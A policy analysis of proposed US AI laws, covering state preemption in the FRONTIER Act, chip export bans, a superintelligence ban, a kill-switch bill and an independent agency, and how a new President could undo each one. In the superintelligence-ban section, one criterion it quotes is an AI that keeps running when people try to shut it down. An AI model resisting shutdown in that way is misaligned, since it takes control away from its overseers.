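The FRONTIER Act's most durable clause would benefit the labs. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing their own duties on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Its targets include safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The ban has no end date and would apply automatically, whereas an order restricting a lab would lapse within 90 days.

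If a later President stopped enforcing the federal requirements, the states could not restore their own. State attorneys general could still sue labs that failed to publish reports or undergo audits. But a state's case would have to wait if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations, so a hostile administration could delay it by filing a weak suit.

The Great American AI Act draft contains a separate clause that would override state laws on how companies build AI models. The clause would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

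On November 19, Trahan outlined a new version of the FRONTIER Act that would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The new version would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Lau and colleagues reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

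Saving the stronger state laws would make American restraint more credible, because a President cannot repeal them. Trump created a Justice Department task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, but it still has to persuade judges. Saving these laws could also make the bill harder to pass. CCIA, a technology trade group, wants one national standard and estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure rests on the group's assumptions about AI adoption and productivity. If Obernolte and other Republicans stop supporting the bill, Trump will have less reason to sign it.

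### The AI OVERWATCH Act and the defense bill

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025 to restrict chip exports. As introduced, the bill would require the government to notify Congress before approving exports of advanced AI chips to China and five other countries. Congress would then have 30 days to pass a joint resolution of disapproval, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*.

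FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that supports the bill, compares this process to the one Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. The comparison gives the bill little support, because Congress has never blocked an arms sale with a joint resolution of disapproval.

A 2025 bill from Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, would be much harder for a President to get around. It would forbid each shipment of advanced AI chips to China unless Congress passed a joint resolution approving it, according to congress.wiki.

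Congress seems to have settled on a direct ban instead. Republican senator Jim Banks got a version of OVERWATCH into the Senate's annual defense bill in July, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. Lau and colleagues describe the updated version as a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China or giving Chinese companies remote access to them. But Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported on December 4 that the sales ban would last at least 18 months. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text.

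The defense bill is a good vehicle because Congress has passed one every year for decades. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got a milder chip measure removed from that year's bill. A year later Nvidia was in a weaker position, partly because of its dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping China obtain restricted chips. The last committee chairman who needed to approve the restrictions did so on December 3.

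The White House had added provisions on Chinese use of overseas data centers but had not endorsed the bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). A veto might not spare Nvidia from the export controls, since Trump vetoed an earlier defense bill in December 2020 and Congress overrode him within days.

A ban on chip sales to China would bind the President, but it would not reassure Beijing, because it restricts China rather than American labs. It could also make a deal on AI restraint harder to reach. If the President wanted to offer chips in return for a Chinese limit on training, he or she would first need a new law. That can take a long time, as it did for Russia, which waited 18 years for permanent relief from a trade restriction.

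### Bans, kill switches and a new agency

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, would go furthest. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Its sponsors define superintelligence partly as the ability to match or exceed human cognitive performance. Crowell & Moring lists other criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research or keep running when people try to shut the system down.

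A definition based on abilities would not become outdated the way a computing threshold does, but courts would have to decide how much faster AI research must become before a system meets the definition. The pause would give the industry a reason to want the agency, much as the 1984 hazardous waste law gave companies a reason to want treatment standards. But the restraint would then depend on an agency whose leaders the President could probably dismiss.

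Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a bill against models capable of recursive self-improvement. The bill would make it a crime for a company's employees to deploy unauthorized systems or disable safeguards. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan has proposed an independent AI safety agency, but under *Slaughter* a President could probably fire its leaders at will.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to be able to shut down their AI systems. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. The bill would not limit what labs train, but it might be easier to agree on because a company could comply without giving up a model.

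Other bills would rely on lawsuits. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to make developers and operators liable when AI agents hack into computers. If a President who disliked the law stopped federal prosecutors from enforcing it, hacked companies could still sue. But they could sue only after being harmed, so liability works better as a deterrent than as a cap.

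The table assumes that repealing a statute takes a majority of the House, 60 senators and the President's signature.

| Measure | Who decides | Who can reverse it | Can the President decline to act? | How it adapts | Ruling that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The companies | Any company for itself; the President for the government | Yes | Freely | None, since it has no legal force |
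| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce and an under secretary | Congress by repeal; the Secretary can let an order lapse | Yes, though states can enforce reports and audits | Yearly review of rules; the threshold can rise but not fall | *Loper Bright*: judges decide what "imminent catastrophic risk" means |
| OVERWATCH, as introduced | The administration, after review by Congress | Two-thirds of both houses can stop a sale he wants | He can refuse any license | Sale by sale | *Chadha*: Congress cannot block a sale without giving him a chance to veto |
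| OVERWATCH, as a ban | Congress | Congress by repeal, or nobody needs to if it expires | He can neglect enforcement | A new law, unless the final text allows exceptions | The 1985 ruling that courts rarely review non-enforcement |
| Superintelligence ban | Congress, then a new agency | Congress by repeal; creating the agency ends the pause | He can neglect enforcement | A definition based on abilities | *Slaughter*, once the agency exists |
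| Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Congress by repeal | Yes, he can have the Secretary order no shutdown | Case by case, after an incident | The 1985 ruling on non-enforcement |
| Independent agency | Its commissioners | Congress by repeal; new commissioners can change its rules | He can replace the commissioners | New rules or licenses | *Slaughter* |

### A new President in January 2029

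Suppose Congress has enacted all of these measures by the end of 2028. A new President takes office on January 20, 2029, and wants to end them within 90 days, by April 20. His party controls the House and has 53 senators, and the filibuster still applies to legislation.

The accord would be the easiest to end, because he could renounce it in a speech on his first day.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order from the previous administration would lapse by April 20 even if the new president did nothing. A lab that the government had stopped in January could then resume training. The reporting and audit requirements would last longer, because raising the computing threshold takes a formal rulemaking and then a delay of at least 180 days. The president could tell the Justice Department not to enforce them, but some state attorneys general would probably still do so.

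If OVERWATCH still had its original review process, a new president could notify Congress of a large chip sale on his first day. He would veto any resolution of disapproval, and opponents could not override him without many votes from his own party. The chips could leave in late February.

A permanent chip ban would be much harder to remove, because his party would be seven votes short of ending a filibuster. He could neglect smuggling cases, but a large chipmaker would hesitate to break the law openly, as Apple and Google hesitated to restore TikTok. But if the ban lasted only 18 months from December 2026, it would have expired in June 2028, before he was elected.

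The pause on advanced AI development would be law even if the new agency did not yet exist. A President could get around it most quickly by announcing that he would not enforce it, as Trump did with the TikTok ban. A lab could then complete a large training run before anyone stopped it. Khanna's criminal penalties might make the lab's employees more cautious, because federal prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges and the next President might want to prosecute. But the first President could pardon the employees before he left office.

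Under the Kill Switch Act, he would only need to avoid ordering a shutdown. The labs would probably keep their switches anyway, since they have their own reasons to stop a system that misbehaves.

A new president whose party held 53 Senate seats could fire the independent agency's commissioners on his first day. If labs needed a license for a large training run, the restraint would hold at first because an empty commission couldn't issue one. But the Senate could confirm replacements within weeks, and the new commissioners could approve every application. Congress could slow them by requiring votes from commissioners of both parties, if the courts allowed it.

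The restraints most likely to survive until April 20 are therefore a permanent chip ban and the state safety laws that Trahan's new draft would leave in place. The President cannot lawfully lift either by himself. But the chip ban does not limit American labs, and the state laws mostly require disclosure, so neither would impose the cap on training that Beijing would want.

### The case against locking in limits now

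Opponents of early lock-in can point to a 1998 law on satellites. After reports that American companies had helped China improve its rockets, Congress used the annual defense bill to put commercial satellites under the export rules for weapons and barred the President from moving them to looser rules. European companies began selling satellites without American parts, and American manufacturers lost much of their market share. In January 2013, Congress restored the President's power to loosen the rules, except for exports to China. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, uses the example to oppose the new chip restrictions.

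The parallel is fairly close. Both times, alarm about China led Congress to use a defense bill to limit the President's discretion over a fast-changing industry, and in the satellite case the correction took 14 years. But the satellite rules applied even to sales to allies, whereas OVERWATCH covers China and a few other hostile countries. The current defense bill would also press allies to stop selling China chipmaking equipment, which would make it harder for foreign companies to replace American ones. The satellite industry was shrinking anyway after the telecommunications boom ended, so the law explains only part of American companies' losses.

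Nobody yet knows which measurements best predict that a model will be dangerous. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, objecting to a three-year ban on state rules, told a panel on AI policy that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His point also applies to a federal cap. A cap passed in 2027 would be about two years old before it first had to bind a new President, and by then a fixed computing threshold might be out of date.

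Supporters can reply that Congress does not have to settle everything at once. Audits and incident reports would help regulators learn which limits are useful, and they would do little harm if the science changed. The case for a cap depends heavily on its exit. In the earlier worked example, a statute without a good exit was worth having only if the chance that the cap was mistaken was no more than 37.5%. A good exit raised that threshold to 75%. Someone who puts the chance at 50% should therefore reject a rigid cap but could accept one with a reliable exit.

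Waiting is also risky, because a later law cannot erase what a lab has learned about training a dangerous model. If Congress waits for an accident to settle the argument, it may also write a worse law in a hurry.

If American labs stopped and Chinese labs continued, the United States could lose its lead and gain little safety. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that competition with China is the argument he hears against safety rules. The argument is a good reason not to adopt an unconditional cap on training, but it is a much weaker objection to audits or a shutdown switch, because a company that loses control of a model can harm Americans whatever China does.

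Congress could make a cap take effect only after inspectors confirmed a matching Chinese limit, but the inspectors would need methods that both governments trusted. Liccardo plans a bill that would let American labs, universities and think tanks work on such methods with Chinese counterparts. That work could begin before either country agreed to a cap.

Large AI companies might support a law because smaller rivals could not afford to comply. Trump is suspicious of industry leaders who want to be regulated, and in September he asked when business leaders had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids favoring large companies because its most expensive requirements apply only to companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI. A licensing system would be more open to the objection that it favors them, since established labs would have the lawyers, test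 results and government contacts to get approval first.

The verifiers are also vulnerable to capture. The biggest labs would hire the organizations that judge them, and the FRONTIER Act would protect those organizations from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. The bill requires rules on conflicts of interest and an annual report from the Government Accountability Office on whether the verifiers are independent. But only the Under Secretary could revoke a verifier's license, and the Under Secretary would work for a Secretary whom the President can fire.
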